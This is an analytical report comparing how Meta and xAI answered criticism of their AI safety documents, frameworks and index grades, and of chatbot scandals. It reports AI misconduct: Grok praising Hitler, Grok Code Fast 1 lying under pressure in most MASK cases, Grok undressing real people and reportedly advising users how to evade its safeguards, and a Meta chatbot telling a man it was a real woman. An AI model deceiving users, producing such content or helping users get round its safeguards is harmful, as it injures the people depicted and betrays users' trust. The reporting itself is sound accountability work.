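xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a card existed. It was willing to admit fault elsewhere, since it apologised that month for Grok's antisemitic posts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had already done the expensive part and was only withholding the write-up, so cost is a poor explanation for the missing card.

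xAI had also promised this kind of disclosure. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as Meta did. The signatories undertook to publish safety frameworks and to be open about their risk assessments. Other developers had lapses too. Nolan noted that Google and OpenAI had recently released models before the cards that went with them. But xAI had published no safety report for any version of Grok.

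xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, grouped the dangers the company had considered under malicious use and loss of control. Microsoft's own tests gave some support to the critics' concern about the model. They found Grok 4 less aligned than the other models Microsoft offered in the same service. It was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

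The timing suggests that the critics had some effect. xAI had been releasing versions of Grok without a model card since November 2023, about 21 months. If its first card had been equally likely to appear at any point in that period, the chance of it appearing in the six weeks after the complaints would have been about 1 in 15. However, xAI published the card together with a safety framework that was already due, and it may have delayed the card to do so. European duties for developers of such models also began that August.

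Timing is much weaker evidence that xAI's later publications responded to criticism. Between August 2025 and August 2026 it issued a card or a framework on at least eight dates, about one every seven weeks, so a new document would soon have followed almost any criticism made that year.

The later cards suggest that xAI had changed its practice, since it would have had little reason to publish them if it had only wanted to end a week of bad publicity. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reported that xAI had tested the model before release. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, described a new filter on user input. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

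The tone of the cards has become more combative, though. In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI described its safeguards as "non-intrusive", said it restricted no legitimate use, and promised never to switch users to a weaker model without telling them, apparently a criticism of competitors. xAI was somewhat defiant of safety researchers in the card, but it also made a concession to them by covering biology, hacking, jailbreaks and mental health.

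xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) carries the date of the model's release, 12 August. Five days later the company corrected its results on four tests, including one on self-harm and one on honesty, and listed the corrections in a public changelog. That is more open than replacing the figures without comment, but it also means that anyone who relied on the card on release day relied on some wrong numbers.

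xAI had made an earlier concession over its system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers. After two incidents in 2025 in which somebody changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, the company began publishing them and promised to keep them up to date. Of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index, only Anthropic also does this. Even so, Willison noticed that xAI blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 on instructions that were missing from the published set. By June 2026 the latest update was from the previous December, according to the Future of Life Institute.

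### What xAI's safety framework required

In February 2025 xAI (2025) issued a draft framework that would apply only to "future models not currently in development". The company promised an updated version within three months, and in May The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that xAI had missed the deadline. xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, about three months late.

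The new framework contained numerical limits, which safety researchers often ask for because it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague one. But xAI said only that it "may utilize" these thresholds. It tied its limit on loss of control to a test called MASK, in which a model answers a neutral question and is then pressured to answer differently. The model is counted as lying if its second answer contradicts the first. xAI would release a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases.

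Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the MASK honesty benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model could lie in 49 cases out of 100 and pass, and a perfectly honest model could still be dangerous, for instance by faithfully following a criminal's instructions. He added that xAI hadn't replied to him.

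About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this broke the 50% limit and that xAI had not directly acknowledged it. In the model card, xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. This may have been a fair judgement about one small model, but a limit will rarely prevent a release if the developer can waive it by explaining why it doesn't matter this time. Programmers also let such models act on their computers, where a false report about what the model has done could cause real trouble.

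xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December with one that it said complied with California's new law on frontier AI. In June 2026 xAI (2026) revised it again, using terms from the European Union's code of practice. The laws are likelier causes of these rewrites than a critical blog post, since xAI cited them and never answered the post.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute looked at xAI's framework in June 2026, shortly before the latest revision. They found some useful analysis of threats, but no defined authority to make decisions, no oversight body and no procedure for how exceeding a limit should affect the decision to release a model. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 had exposed that last gap ten months earlier. xAI had responded much more readily to requests for documents than to requests for rules that might restrict its actions.

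### Meta's frameworks

Meta published its first safety framework in early February 2025, by the deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta described catastrophes it wanted to prevent and scenarios that could lead to them, then asked how much a model would contribute. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would stop developing the model. If it would help significantly without being enough to enable the scenario, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk.

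In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised the way this framework tied its limits to outcomes, but thought Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and had left it unclear who would decide. They also wanted broader risk assessments and more substantial model cards. Barak had been more generous to Meta in July 2025. When he criticised xAI, he named Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek in describing what other developers usually did. Days later, the Future of Life Institute reported that only three of seven companies, not including Meta, did substantive testing for large-scale dangers.

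On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a second version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it significantly updated and more rigorous. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Meta released it with the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, in which the company described its tests of a new model and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Meta later tested a version of the model that reasons for longer and uses several AI agents at once. It concluded in the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that this version stayed within the same risk levels.

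The next model was a harder test of the framework. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, says the model reached the "high risk" level before safeguards. Meta added safeguards, judged that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model. This procedure is better than xAI's with Grok Code Fast 1, where xAI measured a breach and then explained why it didn't matter. However, Meta assessed both the risk and the safeguards itself, so outsiders can see that it followed its own steps but can't be sure that the safeguards work.

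The institute's reviewers had seen Meta's new framework before they gave their grades in 2026. They liked its account of how attacks might happen, but thought it inadequate on chemical and biological dangers. They complained that Meta had kept some thresholds secret and given its board no power over releases. Meta was publishing more about its tests, but the reviewers found that it had weakened its earlier commitment to pause development if a model failed them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar retreats, and Axios led its report with them.

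Staff changes may explain Meta's improvement better than criticism does. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, who had recently written with Hendrycks about the danger of superintelligent systems helping people make biological weapons. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of such dangers, left that November. The reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude after the reorganisation. But a sympathetic adviser isn't always enough, since Hendrycks was advising xAI when it released Grok 4 without a card.

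### The European code that Meta refused to sign

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks. Companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on 18 July and said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He dismissed the code on the grounds that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act itself. The refusal had few consequences for Meta, which still had to obey the Act but could choose how to show that it did. The Future of Life Institute asked Meta in December to reconsider, and the institute's 2026 edition still listed the company as having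 declined.

xAI signed the chapter on safety and security and rejected the others as harmful to innovation. On the part that matters most to AI safety researchers, then, xAI accepted the European request and Meta didn't. Anyone who judged the two firms by this episode alone would get their 2026 ranking backwards.

Signing the code poorly predicted what a company did. Mistral signed it and came last in the Index a year later. Meta did not sign, but in its second framework it promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. The code calls for the same kind of document from its signatories. Meta had not published one by June 2026.

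### How the graders work

The Future of Life Institute's staff collect evidence on each company for every indicator and arrange it in grading sheets. For the 2026 edition they emailed the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Reviewers then gave each company a letter for each area they knew about, judged against a fixed standard rather than against the other companies. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six areas:

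overall score = (sum of six area scores) / 6

Each area counts equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. Reviewers can give some indicators more weight than others within an area. If a company moves from D to D+ in one area, its overall score rises by only about 0.05.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's score | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
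| Meta's rank | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Did Meta answer the survey? | No | No | Yes |
| xAI's score | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| xAI's rank | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Did xAI answer the survey? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The institute noted that, for the first time since the Index began, xAI had not submitted the survey. When a reporter asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, the company sent what was apparently an automatic reply, its standard "Legacy media lies". But xAI had completed that edition's long questionnaire, which Meta had not, so the reply does not show whether xAI was listening to safety researchers.

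xAI's silence in 2026 is hard to read too. The survey arrived just after the last of Musk's co-founders had left, and less than two months before SpaceX listed its shares, when lawyers usually want a company to say as little as possible. Perhaps xAI had stopped caring what the graders thought, but perhaps nobody who used to fill in the form still worked there.

### Why Meta and xAI changed places

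The grades for each area give a better idea of what happened than the overall scores.

| Area | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
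| Information sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

Meta improved in four areas and got worse in one. On current harms, a reviewer cited its reputation over children's safety, the $375 million verdict in New Mexico, and sexual conversations with its chatbots. An old platform problem therefore lowered Meta's grade in a ranking of AI companies, a small example of the crisis-history effect among expert graders.

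xAI lost most of its ground in governance and in information sharing, and its refusal to answer the survey probably contributed to both. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions concerned protection for employees who report safety problems, which is a large part of the governance grade. Answering the survey is also an indicator of information sharing in its own right. If xAI had kept its December grades in these two areas, its score would have been about 0.98 instead of 0.65. It would have finished fifth, still behind Meta.

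Some of xAI's fall may also reflect harsher marking. Besides xAI and Meta, six companies appeared in both editions, and all six scored lower, by 0.17 on average. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's. Two of the eight December reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, both under current harms. Meta's rise of 0.22 is therefore more impressive than it looks, because it was the only one of the eight companies whose score rose.

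xAI's first model card had raised its grade in an earlier edition. The reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment in July 2025, before Grok 4 came out, and a D in December, after it had published several cards. The later drop to D- came partly from what one reviewer called "gaping holes", such as the lack of any tests of whether Grok could automate AI research.

### What the grades leave out

The Index measures how good a company's practices are, not how it responds to criticism. A developer that started with no safety practices and granted every request would probably score lower for the first year or two than one that already tested its models well and ignored every request. A fairer test of responsiveness is to check which of the reviewers' December 2025 requests each company had granted by July 2026.

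Meta had granted about half of the requests, and it granted those for more disclosure more readily than those that would have let others overrule its managers. It had answered the survey, published fuller reports on its models, and carried out more internal and external tests. It had not signed the European code, submitted a report to the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers, or set up a body with clear power to block a release. Meta also gave the institute details of its whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

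xAI granted very little. The reviewers had asked for broader and more independent testing, for somebody with clear responsibility, and for a procedure to follow when a model broke a limit. They made much the same requests again in July. xAI did change its framework in between, so it wasn't standing still, but it hadn't changed the parts they complained about.

The grading was also partly out of date. The 2026 sheets list Grok 4.1 as xAI's main model, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 nearly two months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. At least one entry, on how xAI reports serious incidents, uses the August 2025 framework instead of the December one that replaced it. The newer documents might not have improved the grade, but a reader who wants to know how xAI behaves now should also read them. The institute also cannot verify most of what companies tell it.

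The institute is also not a neutral observer. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in Cumming's announcement of the December edition that American AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the Index's indicators is endorsement of the institute's own statement, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. But Meta and xAI face the same indicators, and nobody from either company had endorsed the statement, so the institute's views are unlikely to explain why one rose while the other fell.

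### Calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, coordinate how fast they advance, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

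Musk offered an endorsement in his post but made no commitment. The post hardly marked a change of mind, since he has been warning about AI since 2014 and told a jury in 2026 that it "could kill us all". The institute's reviewers had already criticized the gap between what Musk says about safety and what his company does. On its own, the post is better evidence of his opinion of AI than of his company's response to critics, though it will look like an early sign of change if xAI now lets evaluators in.

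Zuckerberg responded more coolly. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. A delay is a change in practice and may have cost Meta money, so it deserves more weight than a post. It would also fit Meta's framework, which requires a model that is too risky to wait for better safeguards. But companies also delay models that don't work well enough, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered most. Zuckerberg also used the delay to claim credit for caution while arguing against a collective slowdown.

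Two weeks later, on 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". It is too early to know how closely anyone will check the signatories.

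The accord asks for several things that the institute's reviewers had found missing in July. The reviewers wanted Meta to set up audits of its safety framework and criticised it for giving the board no power over releases. They found that xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body. Appointing an auditor who can publish unwelcome findings would be a larger concession by either company than publishing any model card, but it would be a concession to a president rather than to the researchers who asked first.

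## How the firms answered scandals over chatbot behaviour

A missing safety test rarely makes the news, but a chatbot that flirts with children or praises Hitler does. Both companies had dealt with similar scandals on their platforms for years. If that experience taught them to discount all criticism, they should have responded to the chatbot scandals as slowly as they did to criticism over safety frameworks and system cards, but they should have responded faster if they ignore only the critics who can't hurt them.

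Timing helps distinguish concern about public opinion from concern about legal action. A company that changes course before any regulator or court gets involved probably still cares what people think of it, though its lawyers can often anticipate a lawsuit.

### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

In early August 2025 Reuters asked Meta about "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal guide of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* reported Reuters' findings. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to compliment the looks of a child as young as eight, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

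Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and cut the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children before the report came out on 14 August (the date on Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). Andy Stone, a spokesman, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of departments that had approved them, though a busy reviewer could miss a few bad examples in 200 pages.

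Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about. The rules still allowed the chatbot, for example, to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to engage in romantic roleplay with adults. Meta also declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders could not verify the deletion. The same day, Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman.

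The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) connected the rules to Meta's decision that month to bring in Robby Starbuck, a right-wing activist, as an adviser to address complaints about "woke AI". Starbuck had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and his appointment was part of the settlement. Meta therefore gave way to a news agency and a litigant on separate issues within a few weeks.

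Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August and told Meta to preserve its records. Senator Edward Markey had warned Meta about chatbots and young people in 2023 and asked it to keep minors away from its chatbots. In his *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, he complained that Meta had "disregarded that request" and repeated it. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general warned Meta, xAI and other developers that they would answer for knowingly harming children. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

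Meta then went further in several steps:

- On 29 August 2025 it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters they could use.
- In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off their children's private chats with these characters.
- In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters in all its apps until a new version was ready. They could still use Meta AI, its general assistant.
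- In August 2026 the New Mexico judge's order in the youth-harm case made part of this a legal duty in that state.

By January 2026, therefore, Markey had got part of what he wanted, more than two years after his first letter.

Meta deleted the passages before Hawley, the attorneys general or the Federal Trade Commission had acted, and before the public knew about the rules. The prospect of publicity seems to have been enough. But Meta was already defending lawsuits by New Mexico and dozens of other states over its treatment of young users, and any lawyer who read the questions from Reuters could have foreseen that a jury might see the passages. The suspension in January also came shortly before the New Mexico trial opened. Because the bad publicity and the lawsuits both concerned young users, it is difficult to tell which Meta was responding to.

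Earlier press reports had not led Meta to change the rules either. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual roleplay with teenagers. Meta restricted this on minors' accounts at the time, but the passages were still in its internal rules when Reuters asked about them in August.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The company removed that instruction the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and began deleting the posts. The next day a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, and a Polish minister said he would report xAI to the European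 Commission.

Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July xAI apologised on X for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. xAI said it had removed the instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system.

xAI made its first correction within hours, apparently before anybody had threatened it with legal action. The apology followed the Turkish and Polish complaints, but neither government had asked for one. xAI also had a customer to think about. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced contracts with four AI developers, one of them xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Nobody outside the company can say whether the apology was for that customer, for X's users or for the people Grok had insulted, but on this occasion xAI didn't behave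 like a company with no reputation left to protect.

Removing an instruction did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, wasn't surprised by the posts, because developers first train these models on unfiltered material from the internet. The instruction had made toxic output more likely, but the model had already learned from toxic content in that material. Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial in May 2025. In November it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the remarks to an existing investigation of X.

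### What former employees said about Grok's safeguards

xAI didn't want Grok to praise Hitler, so correcting it cost the company very little. Sexual content was different, because xAI had been building it into the product. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation from February 2026, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. They said that Musk, back at xAI's offices after leaving his government post in May 2025, pushed hard to make Grok more popular. He promoted a new measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to it.

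xAI originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's work, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. Two people said that xAI had dropped this rule by the summer. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress somebody. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out whom to tell at xAI.

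For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, who also had to prevent harms such as cyberattacks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, compared that number with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. That is one safety employee for roughly 28 to 42 million users. The comparison is a little unfair, since a safety team's work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users, but rivals such as OpenAI had dozens of people on similar teams.

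Musk, xAI and X didn't answer the newspaper's detailed questions. Some of the former employees were anonymous, and people who have left a company may resent it, but others had given similar accounts elsewhere. In September 2025, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* summarised a Business Insider investigation, based on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers, which reported that xAI had built "sexy" and "unhinged" modes into Grok. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to his reorganising the company to work faster.

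These accounts show that xAI had plenty of warning, though they don't prove the allegation, now made by several American states, that it weakened its safeguards to gain users. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. By the end of September X's own safety staff, the press and 44 attorneys general had all raised the danger to children in some form. In December xAI added its image-editing tool to X anyway and offered it to anyone with an account.

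### Two weeks of restrictions

The surge of images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Users then asked Grok to undress real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On average, each day of delay meant another 270,000 sexualised images, including about 2,100 that appeared to show children.

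A smaller study by the research group AI Forensics covered the week from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53% of the images in the study's sample showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. The researchers used Google's Gemini to judge age and sex, so the percentages are approximate.

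X's first official reply put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the statement, in which X promised consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content". Musk laughed at some of the altered pictures before the restrictions began.

| Date | What changed | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
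| Early January 2026 | X removed the media tab from Grok's account | Making the images, which were now harder to browse |
| 8 January | X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying users | Paying for it, or using the separate Grok app |
| 14 January | Grok's account stopped editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users | Using the Grok app in the United States |
| From 14 January | X and xAI blocked such images where they are illegal | Using them where they are legal, or hiding one's location |
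| By October 2026 | xAI blocked pornographic images on the separate Grok service for British users | Using it from other countries |

Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reported that the media tab was removed before Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, first made contact. The removal may therefore have been a response to publicity alone, but it only made the pictures less visible.

Several governments had acted by the time X restricted the tool itself. On 2 January India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing, and French ministers referred the images to prosecutors. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reported that Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and demanded an answer by 9 January. X introduced the paywall the day before that deadline. Critics said the company was now charging for the abuse. A paywall doesn't help the women in the pictures,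 though it makes abusers easier to identify because they have to give payment details.

On 14 January X announced its most important restriction, which stopped Grok's public account from undressing real people in pictures, even for subscribers. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation two days earlier, and California's attorney general opened one on the day of the announcement. Storey reported in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that X had promised to block such pictures in places "where it's illegal", but that users could get round this with a VPN, which disguises their location. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford University, told PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the companies seemed to be adding safeguards gradually under pressure from regulators and the public.

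The regional block helps to separate legal pressure from reputational pressure. People in Britain and the United States saw the same pictures and read much the same news, so concern for reputation should have led xAI to protect people in both countries. Yet Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make the images in the Grok app after the announcement. Musk gave the reason when he wrote that Grok's operating principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state". Only the restriction on Grok's public account, where anyone could see the results, applied everywhere.

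Musk remained defiant throughout. He accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor, and posted about Grok's growing use. In January he said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok, "Literally zero", according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). His denial doesn't directly contradict the non-profit's estimate of 23,000, which was for sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, many of whom could have been wearing something. But it was narrower than the complaint from X's critics, which was about sexualised images.

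### What the regulators achieved

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, and the Philippines soon followed. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards. Blocking was the quickest penalty available and the easiest to lift, but it also affected everyone in those countries who used Grok harmlessly.

The European Commission moved more slowly. In early January it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January it opened a formal case. One issue, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), is whether X should have sent the Commission a risk assessment before it added Grok's new functions to the platform. In early December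 2026 Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. She feared that a weak result would make it harder to enforce the same law against less clear-cut harms, such as disinformation.

By October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision, but it had obtained some changes. It found that accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X in some circumstances, and X fixed this. For British users, xAI restricted the separate Grok service and stopped its companion chatbots, including a flirtatious one called Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations.

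Some of these changes went beyond what Ofcom could demand. Ofcom had said in January that it couldn't investigate how people made illegal images within the separate Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots incompletely. xAI still restricted the service after Ofcom raised the matter. But ministers had just promised to strengthen the law if necessary, so xAI may have been trying to avoid a new law rather than please a regulator. The January restrictions were also unreliable. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) notes that Grok kept making sexualised images for Reuters reporters even when they told it the subjects hadn't consented.

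In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its affiliates on 23 November, and New Mexico sued Musk and xAI on 1 December. New Mexico wants up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, the same amount it has sought from Meta over Cambridge Analytica. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, Virginia alleges that people can still get round the safeguards and that Grok sometimes advised users how. Oregon alleges that xAI sent the national centre for missing children more than 135,000 reports of suspected exploitation, but that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to use.

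The company's tone had changed by then. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contrasted Musk's laughter in January with the long statement that X issued after the November lawsuits, which called the protection of children "non-negotiable". X still blamed users for breaking its rules, and in July xAI had sued one of them. X also claimed to have acted "promptly" earlier in the year, though it had taken eight days to impose the paywall and 14 to stop its public account from undressing people. But lawyers would advise a company facing three states in court to issue a sober statement, and SpaceX had had outside shareholders to reassure since its listing in June.

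### Scandals and missing documents compared

Both firms answered these scandals faster than they answered complaints about their safety documents, at least once the scandals were in the headlines.

| Criticism | Time to first substantive change | Depth of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules on chats with minors | Days | Passages cut; wider limits for teenagers later |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Hours | Posts and instructions removed; similar answers returned |
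| Grok's sexualised images | 8 days | Paywall, then limits that varied by country |
| No system card for Grok 4 | Six weeks | Card published; later models had them too |
| xAI's framework too weak to stop a release | None in over nine months | Main gap remained |
| Meta should test and publish more | Four months | New framework and fuller reports |

Faster responses weren't always better. xAI's first system card led to regular publication, but its first restriction on the image tool still let anyone who paid use it. A company under pressure to act within days tends to choose whatever its engineers can finish in that time.

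The firms' response times also depend on when one starts counting. Measured from the widely seen post of June 2025, X took more than six months to restrict the undressing of women. Meta took more than two years to give Markey part of what he had asked for. xAI had released versions of Grok without a system card for about 21 months. Before the scandals made headlines, both firms had been slow to act on warnings about children and on requests for safety documents. The main difference is that a chatbot scandal can suddenly become too big to ignore, which seldom happens with a missing document.

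One reason may be that chatbot scandals have visible victims. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over explicit pictures that Grok had made of her, and said on television that it kept making them after acknowledging that she didn't consent. When a developer fails to publish a test for biological weapons, there is no victim to give that kind of interview. But visible victims weren't enough on their own, because women had been complaining about Grok for months before X acted.

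The facts are also simpler. Anyone can understand that a chatbot shouldn't flirt with an eight-year-old, and Meta's spokesman didn't try to defend it. But a company can argue at length over whether MASK measures the right kind of dishonesty, and few people outside the field will know who is right. This helps explain why Meta gave way at once over children but kept the less familiar rule allowing false stories with a disclaimer.

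Existing law seems to have mattered most to how far xAI's changes went, as the regional blocks suggest. It explains less about xAI's response to the antisemitic posts, which were mostly legal in the United States but which xAI corrected fastest. Pressure from advertisers is the weakest of the usual explanations, because Meta cut its passages before any advertiser could have read about them, and X had already lost many of the companies that object to unpleasant content.

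How much a firm stands to lose by giving way matters at least as much as the kind of criticism. A firm loses almost nothing by deleting a few instructions or a passage in a rulebook, and xAI and Meta made such changes within days. Restricting a popular image tool drives users away, as the fall in Grok's downloads later suggested, and xAI did it in stages. A rule that could stop the release of a model might hurt a firm more than either change, and xAI hasn't adopted one. The Grok 4 card is the exception, since xAI may have needed only to write it up, but took six weeks without a scandal or a regulator behind the request.

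Both kinds of criticism apply to the risk assessments that X must give the European Commission under the Digital Services Act. X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built the chatbot into the platform. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The legal duty to report risks wasn't enough to make X examine its own chatbot, and the Commission opened its case about the missing assessment only after the pictures had spread.

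## Whether scandal history explains the difference

If years of platform scandals made X careless about Grok, other AI developers tied to platforms with a history of scandal should be careless too, and developers without that history should be more careful. The AI Safety Index of July 2026 allows a rough check because its reviewers judged nine companies on the same scale.

### Nine companies compared

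| Company | Platform-scandal history | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | None | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes: YouTube and privacy cases | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | None | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Some: counterfeit goods and an antitrust fine at its shopping sites | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes, through X | F | 0.65 |
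| DeepSeek (China) | None | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | None | F | 0.33 |

Google has had plenty of platform scandals too. In 2019 it paid $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had collected children's data, and in March 2026 the Los Angeles jury assigned it 30% of the damages and Meta the rest. Its AI laboratory still earned a C. Mistral and DeepSeek have no comparable past, and both scored below Meta and xAI. Platform scandals therefore don't rule out a fairly good grade, and companies without them can still get a low one. Leaving out Alibaba, which is hard to classify, the three companies with a clear history of scandals average 1.33 and the five without one average 1.32.

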